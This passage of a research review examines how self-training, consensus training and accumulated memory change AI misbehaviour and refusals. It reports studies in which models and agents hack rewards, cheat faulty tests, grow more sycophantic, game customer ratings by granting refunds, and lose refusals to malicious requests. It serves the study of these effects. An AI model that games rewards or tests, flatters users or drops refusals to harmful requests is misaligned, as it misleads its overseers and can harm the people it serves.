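The experiments used seven consistency methods, none of which was a majority vote. One picked whichever of three responses the model assigned the highest probability. Another produced three responses by different sampling procedures and used a separate ranking model to choose one. A third kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer to the same question in another format. In the fourth, the model revised its own draft, and in the fifth, it graded its own response. The last two changed the training objective so that the model would react to a prompt with a misleading addition as it did to the plain version.

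| Problem | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 points |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 points |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 points |

The average changes cover only the first five methods on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but the counts in the table add up to 682. They seem to count 80 runs of the last two methods in the total and 160 in the statistical tests.

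Reward hacking and sycophancy both began at a little over three quarters, but one usually fell and the other usually rose, so the starting rate did not determine the direction of change. Emergent misalignment, the clearest minority behaviour in the table, became rarer in most runs, but the average fall was only about a tenth of the starting rate. According to the majority map, a vote among five samples would have cut it from 18% to about 4% in one round if the misbehaviour had been equally common on every question.

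### When selection favours a behaviour

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that generate several responses and train on the best-scoring one. Suppose a method draws k independent responses to a prompt and gives each a score s. Define

η(s) = the probability that a response with score s is misbehaviour

If η(s) never falls as the score rises, the selected response is at least as likely to be misbehaviour as a randomly chosen one, and increasing k never lowers that likelihood. If η(s) never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

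The proof depends on how high the best score tends to be. All k scores must be at or below a threshold t for the best one to be, so

P(best score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ

The right-hand side shrinks as k grows, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical score. The chance of selecting misbehaviour is the average of η at the best score, so if η rises with the score, higher best scores raise that chance.

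Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time and a method picks the highest-scoring of three responses. If every refusal outscores every compliant response, the method selects a refusal whenever one appears, which happens in 27% of groups. If the scores are unrelated to refusing, refusals stay at 10%. If every compliant response scores higher, the method selects a refusal only when all three responses are refusals, which happens in 0.1% of groups. A scoring method can therefore make a minority refusal more common, which a plain majority vote between refusing and complying cannot do when the samples are independent.

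In the experiments, selection explained little of the change in most cases. Africa and Mani grouped responses by score and found that the rate of misbehaviour usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups, so picking the top-scoring response could not have changed it much. They also varied k from 1 to 16 for one model trained to hack rewards. With k = 1 there is nothing to select, but training still reduced reward hacking about as much as with the best larger k, and for two of the three methods the reduction was greater.

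They suggest that the main cause is a shift in the whole distribution of training text, regardless of which response the method picks for each prompt. They tested this with a control in which the model wrote one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and was then trained on these responses. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so training on a model's own text was enough to reduce both. The average falls were smaller, at 7.1 and 0.8 percentage points. This control removes scoring, but choosing the most probable token still steers the text towards the model's typical responses, so it can't show whether text that kept the model's full variety would have the same effect.

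By contrast, sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control and rose by about 4 points with the five methods that score, filter or revise. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to those extra steps, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 25% across all the consistency methods. In comparisons between matched runs, only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The control also used a lower sampling temperature than most of the methods, which could explain some of the difference.

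### Uniform behaviour seems to survive

Africa and Mani attribute the contrast between sycophancy and reward hacking to sycophancy being more coherent. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the tricks for gaming a check varied widely. To measure this, they compared how Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters responded to the same prompts. The two models' responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because this compares two models, it is indirect evidence about how much a single model's responses vary between samples.

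Khattar and colleagues' stock refusals fit the same pattern. In both studies, the behaviour that models expressed most uniformly tended to become more common. If that holds generally, consensus training would preserve refusals that always take the same form and weaken those whose reasons vary with the request, even if the model refused equally often in both cases.

The pattern may change with model size. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, none of the 10 runs reduced reward hacking, and its average rate rose by 23 percentage points. All 10 runs reduced emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make the hacks stable enough to survive consensus training. They trained these models with only one random seed, so the reversal needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply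 to the far larger ones that companies release.

The effect also depended on prior training. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama model but hardly changed it in the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani note that earlier researchers had used the last two of the seven methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Such models usually answer correctly when a prompt contains no misleading suggestion, so it helps to train them to give the same answer when a prompt does contain one. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on plain prompts, so consistency training taught them to repeat sycophantic answers.

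Another experiment was closer to commercial practice. An independent reward model, trained to judge response quality, chose the best of several candidates. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 15, but sycophancy fell in only 2. Sycophancy rose by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Harmful requests after consistency training

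Africa and Mani also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests on which models score from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. One of the paper's appendices mistakenly describes the increase as an improvement in safety, although the main text and the caption of the corresponding chart treat lower scores as safer.

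The increase in willingness to answer harmful requests is small in absolute terms but very consistent. It happened even in runs where the misbehaviour the researchers had deliberately trained became rarer. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could therefore miss the increase and conclude that consistency training had made the model safer.

The rise in StrongREJECT scores may reflect lost refusals, or it may reflect a recovered ability to write useful answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to harmful answers that are specific and convincing, so a model can also score near zero because its answers are useless. The first round of fine-tuning may have damaged the models, and later training on longer or more coherent text may have restored some of this ability. Separate counts of refusals and useless answers would be needed to distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with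 the greedy control also covers only the four trained problems, so it doesn't show whether ordinary self-training would raise the StrongREJECT score as much.

### A refusal in a mixed population

No published experiment appears to have tested what consensus training does to a principled refusal held by a minority of agents. Khattar and colleagues used voting among samples from a single model, and most of their requests were plain attempts to obtain harmful material. Africa and Mani used no majority vote, and their methods acted on the outputs of one model at a time. Neither study included a case like the inspection dates.

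*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of a mixed population. Its method is meant to keep what several training datasets have in common while removing bad habits that only some of them teach. It trains a separate teacher model on each dataset, combines the teachers' predictions for each next token, and uses the combination to write new responses. A fresh student model then trains on those responses. The simplest way to combine the predictions is to give each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

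Consensus training removes traits that belong to a single teacher. In one test, two teachers both ended their responses with a joke, but each opened with its own unusual word. The student kept the joke in 301 of 320 responses and never used either opening word. A pilot with eight teachers, each with a distinct opening, used the teachers' combined predictions without training a student. None of the openings appeared in 128 responses, while the joke appeared in 117.

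Requiring unanimity can also remove behaviour that most teachers share. When only three of four teachers had learned to add the joke, it appeared in none of the 128 responses. Narang and colleagues recovered it by using the third-highest of the teachers' probabilities for each token instead of the lowest, so that three teachers were enough to support a token. The joke then appeared in 104 of 128 responses from the combined teachers and in 115 of 128 from the student.

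The choice of rule had the opposite effect on harmful advice. In another experiment, three teachers had trained on bad medical advice and a fourth on good advice. A student trained under the three-teacher rule gave bad advice in 36 of 80 responses. A different rule kept a change from the original model only if all four teachers had moved in the same direction, so it excluded the shift toward bad advice that only three of them shared. A student trained under that rule gave bad advice in 2 of 80 responses.

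A small calculation shows what these rules could do to the tenth agent's refusal. Suppose the first word of a response decides whether an agent complies. Nine agents give compliance a probability of 90% and refusal 10%, while the tenth gives them 5% and 95%. The options for combining them give very different refusal rates:

| Rule | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Average all ten agents | 18.5% |
| Require support from six agents | 10% |
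| Use the lowest probability from any agent | 67% |

The last rule lets the tenth agent veto compliance, but only because that agent gives refusal a higher probability than the others give compliance. If it gave compliance a probability of 20% instead, the refusal rate would be 33%. Because the agents disagree, the rule that keeps only unanimous changes would revert to the original model's behaviour. It would preserve a refusal that the original model had and nine agents lost, but discard one that only the tenth agent had learned.

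Narang and colleagues did not test refusals. Their medical teacher models also used the same few datasets and differed mainly in their random seeds, so they disagreed less than independently developed agents might.

Dissent may also disappear before anyone collects the transcripts. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes groups of ten agents in which two had instructions meant to make them think as individuals. These two did not change the group and instead adopted its emphasis on harmony. The experiment involved no training, but a successor model trained on transcripts like these would have little dissent to learn from, even if the developer kept every transcript.

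## Experiments on self-training without a vote

Models that train on their own outputs can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even without a vote. Something other than consensus must cause this decline, and it may also contribute to the declines seen in experiments that do use votes.

### Training on tasks that a program checks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of self-training. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and then solves them. A program runs the code to check each solution, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's samples agree.

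The first three columns of the table show the percentage of harmful requests that the model responded to safely, before and after self-training. The last column shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
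| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, such as the first HarmBench one, a difference of 18 requests out of 400. But it can't explain the drops of about 6 to 9 percentage points that every model showed on SALAD-Bench, which has over 21,000 requests. Shao and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter models every 10 steps during a 200-step run, and the models' safety declined gradually.

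A response may be scored as safe because it is useless rather than because the model refused. Self-training made these models much better at mathematics and mostly better at coding, so part of the fall in the first three columns may reflect greater ability. The RedCode-Gen figures measure refusals directly. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

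Those 50 refusals were probably majority responses, because Shao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always gives its most likely response. A majority vote on those requests would therefore have kept most of the refusals, but training on unrelated coding tasks removed almost all of them.

The other two systems also became less safe. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on the resulting solutions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did worse on 2,000 tests of agent safety, although Shao and colleagues show the decline only in a chart. SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains on increasingly difficult tasks based on its own recent failures. Its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on tests with phishing websites.

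SEAgent may have completed more harmful tasks partly because it had become more competent in general. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a video player, for instance, rose from 11.8% to 35.3%. But it also showed unsafe intentions more often in most categories, and it carried out harmful instructions that the original agent had explicitly refused.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

When a model trains on something new, it can lose something it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This would explain the Absolute-Zero results without assuming that agreement or who wrote the training data mattered. Shao and colleagues examined the self-generated data and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful.

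Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the correct solutions from an Absolute-Zero run, without the rewards. The share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after training with rewards, so the rewards were not necessary for the drop. The researchers suspect that pressure to improve at the task is the main cause. They didn't train a comparison model on human-written solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-generated data are worse for safety than other data.

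Other researchers find the same loss without self-training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on benign datasets can degrade safety behaviour and tries to counter this by adding well-chosen safety examples. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the original safety training so that refusals better withstand later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or grade-school mathematics.

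Forgetting can weaken any behaviour that the new data don't exercise, including one that started as the majority response, while training on a vote strengthens the majority response on the prompts it covers. Khattar and colleagues' experiments with votes fit a mixture of the two effects. Training on votes about harmful requests mostly made the models safer, which forgetting can't explain. But forgetting explains at least as well as agreement why refusals weakened after training on mathematics and ordinary instructions. Training on mathematics alone had little effect in most cases, so new training data don't always cause forgetting.

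*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that, after benign training in reasoning, models often still recognised that they should refuse a harmful request but then reasoned their way to helping. A small amount of training on safety reasoning could restore their refusals, so by the definitions used here the refusals had been suppressed rather than erased.

Self-generated data can make a model safer if it contains the right examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) prompts a model to produce refusals with reasoning and then trains it on them. A version that didn't steer the model towards refusing didn't improve safety as much. Removing the reasoning from the training data also weakened the effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on the safety tests, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5% to 44.4%. Developers who keep refusals in their training data therefore have grounds to keep the reasoning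 too.

A developer could separate the effect of voting from that of forgetting by training copies of one model on the same doubtful instructions for the same number of steps, using majority labels for some copies and randomly chosen responses from the same model for others. Africa and Mani's control, which trained models on their own most probable text, comes close to this for several kinds of misbehaviour. None of the self-training experiments here includes this comparison for principled refusals.

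### Refusals that disappear without retraining

Accumulated notes can have a similar effect on a model whose weights never change. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder. Over three rounds of software repairs, the agent wrote notes summarising strategies from its earlier attempts. Adding these notes to its prompt lowered its refusal rate on requests for malicious code from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other quarter of its responses with the notes were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

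Since the weights had not changed, removing the notes should bring the refusals back. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. But a developer who trained a successor on this agent's transcripts could make the notes' effect last by building it into the successor's weights.

Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, a customer-service agent remained stable for dozens of simulated interactions. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. Soon afterwards, around round 60, it became much less safe. One rewarded case was enough to cause this change, whereas the decline under Absolute-Zero was gradual.

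Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from benign experience. Adding experience of refusing reduced unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had learned from experience, without weight updates, with agents that had not. The experienced agents produced 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, and the others produced 833. The experienced agents also completed more of the 720 tasks, 340 compared with 257. Failures and completed tasks both rose by about a third, so some of the extra failures may have occurred because the agents got further with their work.

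One experiment by Shao and colleagues used a process similar to voting but did not train a model. They used software called AFlow to search for the sequence of steps that gave the best results on coding problems. The search produced a workflow that writes three answers and combines them. The refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% with a single answer to 5.6% with this workflow.

A majority vote among three independent answers would have reduced a 36.3% refusal rate to 30%. If the workflow refused only when all three answers did, the rate would have been 4.8%, which is much closer to the observed rate. These estimates are rough because they assume the same refusal rate on every request. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could select a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful, which also suggests that it selects for detail.

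### A theorem about closed societies of agents

A more ambitious argument holds that safety must decline whenever a society of agents improves itself without outside contact. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, compare the society's outputs with an ideal distribution, π\*, which represents human standards of safety. If Pₜ is the distribution from which the society draws its training data in round t, their measure of how unsafe it has become is

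D(π\* ‖ Pₜ) = the sum of π\*(z) · log(π\*(z) / Pₜ(z)) over all outputs z

This divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It grows when the society rarely produces outputs that are highly probable under the human standard.

In each round, the society pools its agents' outputs, may filter them by some internal rule, draws N samples and trains every agent to fit them. The argument then has four steps:

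1. Each new state depends only on the previous one, because nobody consults the human standard again.
2. The agents' parameters, Θ, therefore cannot gain information about that standard: I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ).
3. Some safe outputs are so rare that the N samples often miss them, by the absence formula described earlier.
4. When the samples contain neither a set of safe outputs A nor anything near it, training is assumed to shrink its probability, so that the expected new value is at most (1 − η) · Pₜ(A) + r. Here η is a fixed fraction and r is a remainder.

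Wang and colleagues conclude that rare safe outputs steadily tend to disappear, which increases the divergence. Either unsafe outputs replace them, or the society keeps only a narrow range of safe outputs.

### Is the decline inevitable?

The inequality in step 2 rules out an increase in information but doesn't require a decrease. If a society retained everything it knew about human standards, the two sides would be equal. The inequality also assumes that the standard is uncertain. If π\* is one fixed distribution, both sides are zero because there is nothing to learn about it in this technical sense.

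A closed society can also start to behave more safely without receiving any new information, for example by training on majority votes, an internal filter which the framework allows. Suppose the human standard is to refuse a certain harmful request 99% of the time, and the agents refuse it 70% of the time. One round of training on five-sample majority votes would raise their refusal rate to 83.7%. Counting only refusal and compliance, the divergence from the standard would fall from 0.31 to 0.14 (with natural logarithms).

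Voting had this effect in most of Khattar and colleagues' tests, even though nobody labelled the answers as safe or harmful. The prompts came from outside, so the models weren't a completely closed society.

The predicted decline therefore depends on the last two steps, which apply only once a safe behaviour has become very rare, with a probability of around 1/N or lower. A refusal in 10% of 1,000 transcripts is far above that level, and the theorem doesn't prove that the society will reach it.

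Even then, the assumption in step 4 doesn't guarantee that the behaviour becomes rarer on average. If a successor exactly copies 1,000 transcripts, a refusal that occurs 0.1% of the time drops to zero in the 37% of cases where the sample misses it, as the assumption allows. In the other 63%, its average rate rises to about 0.16%, so the average across all cases is still 0.1%. Drift will probably remove the refusal eventually, but it doesn't lower this average.

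How well the assumption fits a real network depends on which examples are similar enough to a behaviour to maintain it. Examples of refusing to falsify invoices might be similar enough to maintain refusals to change inspection dates. The experimental evidence is mixed. Training on unrelated tasks nearly eliminated refusals in the Absolute-Zero coding models but barely affected them in most of Khattar and colleagues' models.

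Safety is "always vanishing" in the paper's subtitle, but in the corollary isolated self-evolution only "typically" moves towards degradation. "Typically" is closer to what the argument can support, although it too needs evidence about how often real systems meet the conditions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated selection of locally successful updates as a possible cause of drift, and adds that usefulness and safety need not conflict.

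Wang and colleagues liken declining safety to rising entropy in a closed system. The comparison doesn't strengthen the argument, because one of the failures they describe is an agent that repeats the same reply, which is a loss of entropy. The inequality does establish the narrower point that agents in an isolated society have no way to find out that they all share a mistaken idea of what people want, or that human standards have changed.

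### Twenty rounds and an online forum

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds, both built on Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions, a second agent learned to solve them, and the results then updated the first agent. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory.

The agents were tested on 50 harmful requests combined with an automated attack designed to defeat refusals. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), the first system's average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the system with memory, but that system's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell more steeply.

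The trend fits the theory, but it doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. Neither system was compared with a version that received outside feedback, and forgetting would produce a similar decline. The agents were also scored under attack, starting at a high 3.6, so the experiment measures how well they resisted an attack, which may differ from how often they refuse ordinary harmful requests. An average harmfulness score also can't show whether any particular minority refusal disappeared.

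Wang and colleagues took further examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine. Agents replying to a post about destroying human civilisation added details instead of objecting. Another agent repeatedly praised the "insightful architecture" of a call to overthrow humanity.

These cases show that agents can reinforce one another's statements. They don't test the theorem, because they involve no retraining. Wang and colleagues chose them from the forum without measuring how common such exchanges were. Some of the behaviour can also be read more charitably. In an exchange presented as collusion over a leaked password-like key, the replies advised people not to use the key and to replace it.

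### Dividing the data among several models

The structure of a population of models can affect how quickly self-training damages it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

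A single model did best at first because it had the most original data, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over the ten rounds, groups of four performed best for both model families in the main experiment. Groups of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but they improved over time. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the best group size over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16.

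Hodel and West suggest that the benefit arises because text from other models can contain patterns that a model has not already learned, and because dividing the data exposes each model to less poor-quality text per round. Their other tests indicate that the smaller amount of data cannot fully explain the result. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text helped the single model most, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

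The experiment measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, so it provides little evidence about rare refusals. Pooling the models' data and redistributing it at random could also dilute such refusals. If only one of 16 models refuses to falsify records, its transcripts make up a sixteenth of the pool and are spread thinly across all the successors. The pool still contains the refusals, but there may be no successor that refuses consistently.

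### A rare class that only appears stable

Counting how often a behaviour occurs can miss changes in the behaviour itself. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied this with pictures of clothing. They trained each image generator on 128 pictures. Bags made up 20% of the real pictures. In one test, 72 of the pictures were real and 56 came from the previous generator, with small random changes added before training.

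After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. But the share of typical bags, those the classifier recognised most clearly, had fallen to 57% of its original level. Without the random changes, it fell only to 82%. The changes had altered some T-shirts enough that the classifier labelled them as bags, and had made many typical bags less typical.

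Refusals could change in a similar way. Audits might show a steady refusal rate of 10% even as a model stops giving reasoned refusals when asked to falsify records and starts giving stock refusals to harmless requests. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used small image generators.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to forecast such losses without running every sequence of generations in full. They define failure as a typical-example share below half of its original level after six rounds. The probability of failure is

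R = μ · P₀ · P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄ · P₅ · h

μ gives the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the first training set. Each P gives the probabilities of moving from one number to another in a single round, and h gives the probability of failure for each final number. The researchers estimate these probabilities from short pilot runs and many generators trained for one generation.

Across four settings with clothing pictures, the forecasts differed from the observed failure rates by 3.1 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, based on the assumption that each generator copies the proportions in its training data, was off by 10.8 points and underestimated the risk in all four settings. In the test with 72 real pictures and random changes, for instance, the simpler forecast was a 21% chance of failure, but the observed rate was 35%. The Wright-Fisher model is based on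 the same copying assumption, so it may also underestimate the risk for some real generators.

The method's forecasts are less reliable when a generator's behaviour changes from one generation to the next. On two-dimensional test data, their average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of generator, but 16.4 points for the tenth, whose outputs drifted further from the original data each round. Nobody has shown that the method works for refusals in language models.

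### Logs are not independent votes

When a developer trains on the logs of many agents, the transcripts may not be separate evidence of what a model tends to do, because agents can influence one another. Vaid tested networks of 256 coding agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

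Treating those logs as independent votes would greatly exaggerate the model's own tendency to cheat. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. The copying would also be hard to detect by looking for duplicate code, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own.

Cheating can influence other agents even after a reviewer rejects it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. If a developer excludes rejected work from the training data but leaves it in a record that agents can read, the cheating can still spread to the transcripts used for training.

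Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by posting a warning about the faulty test. After three rounds, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A developer who keeps only typical transcripts might discard these warnings, even though they helped other agents stay honest.

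The copied behaviour mostly faded when the context changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The agents' weights had not changed, so a fresh start could remove most of the effect. That remedy might no longer work if a successor trained on the earlier logs learned to cheat without seeing another agent do it.

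## Loss of variety observed in released models

Released chat models tend to give less varied answers than the raw text predictors they are built from. This loss of variety is only indirect evidence about consensus training, because the models have usually gone through several kinds of post-training and there is little evidence that developers trained them on majority votes. It does show how much variety a model may already have lost before developers take a majority vote over its answers.

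Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They had 7-billion-parameter models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the outputs that people are predicted to prefer, varied much less in vocabulary and meaning than models that had only imitated example summaries. The summaries contradicted one another about as often under both kinds of training, and a first test on general instructions found no meaningful difference in variety. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced variety further, although it should have protected it.

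### Variety at each stage of post-training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released three lines of models that share one base model:

- **Think** imitates about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, then trains on preference pairs, then on rewards for answers that a program can check.
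- **Instruct** starts from Think's imitation stage, imitates about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then goes through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each final answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

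| Line | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Another measure in the paper estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set of 16. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

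No single training method accounts for these losses, since Think lost most of its variety during imitation and Instruct lost much of its variety on preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, because two teachers supply a narrower range of answers than many sources do. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the data's effect because the starting model, the sources and the format all changed together. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the Instruct data drop the reasoning traces and replace older models' answers with GPT-4.1's. Think may also have lost little variety on preference pairs because it had little left.

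RL-Zero's 93% came at a price. Its models solved 50–61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Other studies trace the loss to different sources or question whether it is universal. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found that preference training reduced diversity while imitation preserved it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' outputs are more varied than their target data, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers used to separate speakers in chat prompts make output less varied, even at high temperature.

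### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Any drop in the second measurement means that the correct answers also became less varied.

| Task | Share of the fall due to narrowing among right answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
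| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, over 90% of the loss of variety came from removing wrong programs. The correct programs may still have become more alike in ways this measure misses. A comparison of their structure suggests they did, although the figures Karouzos and colleagues quote for Think and the base model come from different test sets.

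In open-ended story writing, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the variety of those stories fell by 63%. This training helps a reader who wants one good story, but it may not help a developer who samples thousands of stories as training data.

The narrowing also reduces the benefit of voting. A vote among 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school maths by 24 percentage points, but raised Think's by only 0.4, because its samples nearly always agreed. Consensus training on such prompts would therefore have few minority answers left to remove.

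### Why voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA

Voting across samples lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested. They explain that the models converge on the misconception, so more samples only repeat it.

The majority map predicts the same effect, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found it in small models on hard science questions. On most of the problems, a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample.

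However, this explanation is incomplete for TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues compared the vote with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token each time, and a model that assigns a high probability to a misconception would usually produce it under greedy decoding too. The vote does worse only on questions where the greedy answer is right but most samples are wrong. Voting also hurt the base model, so post-training can't be the only cause, though it may increase the effect.

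### Varied wording and varied views

A model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea. On story prompts, Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Variety of meaning also differs from variety of values. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, Think's imitation stage removed 78% of the base model's variety. Yet the finished model's answers contradicted one another more often than they supported one another, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent. They conclude that their measures can detect that outputs have narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost.

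A measure of average similarity could also score a refusal as close to an agreement, because a note declining to change an inspection date may share most of its words with a note confirming the change.

### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models from across the industry for repetition, and they report results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, based on real users' queries, 50 times each at temperature 1.0. On their similarity scale, randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

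Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from another company were at the top of that range. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote identical ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but developers keep too much of their training private for anyone to check. A developer who pools answers from several models may get fewer independent opinions than there are models.

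The size of the effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to different requests are a very weak baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs answering the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison implied.

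Nobody has collected comparable answers from people, either. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might favour it too.

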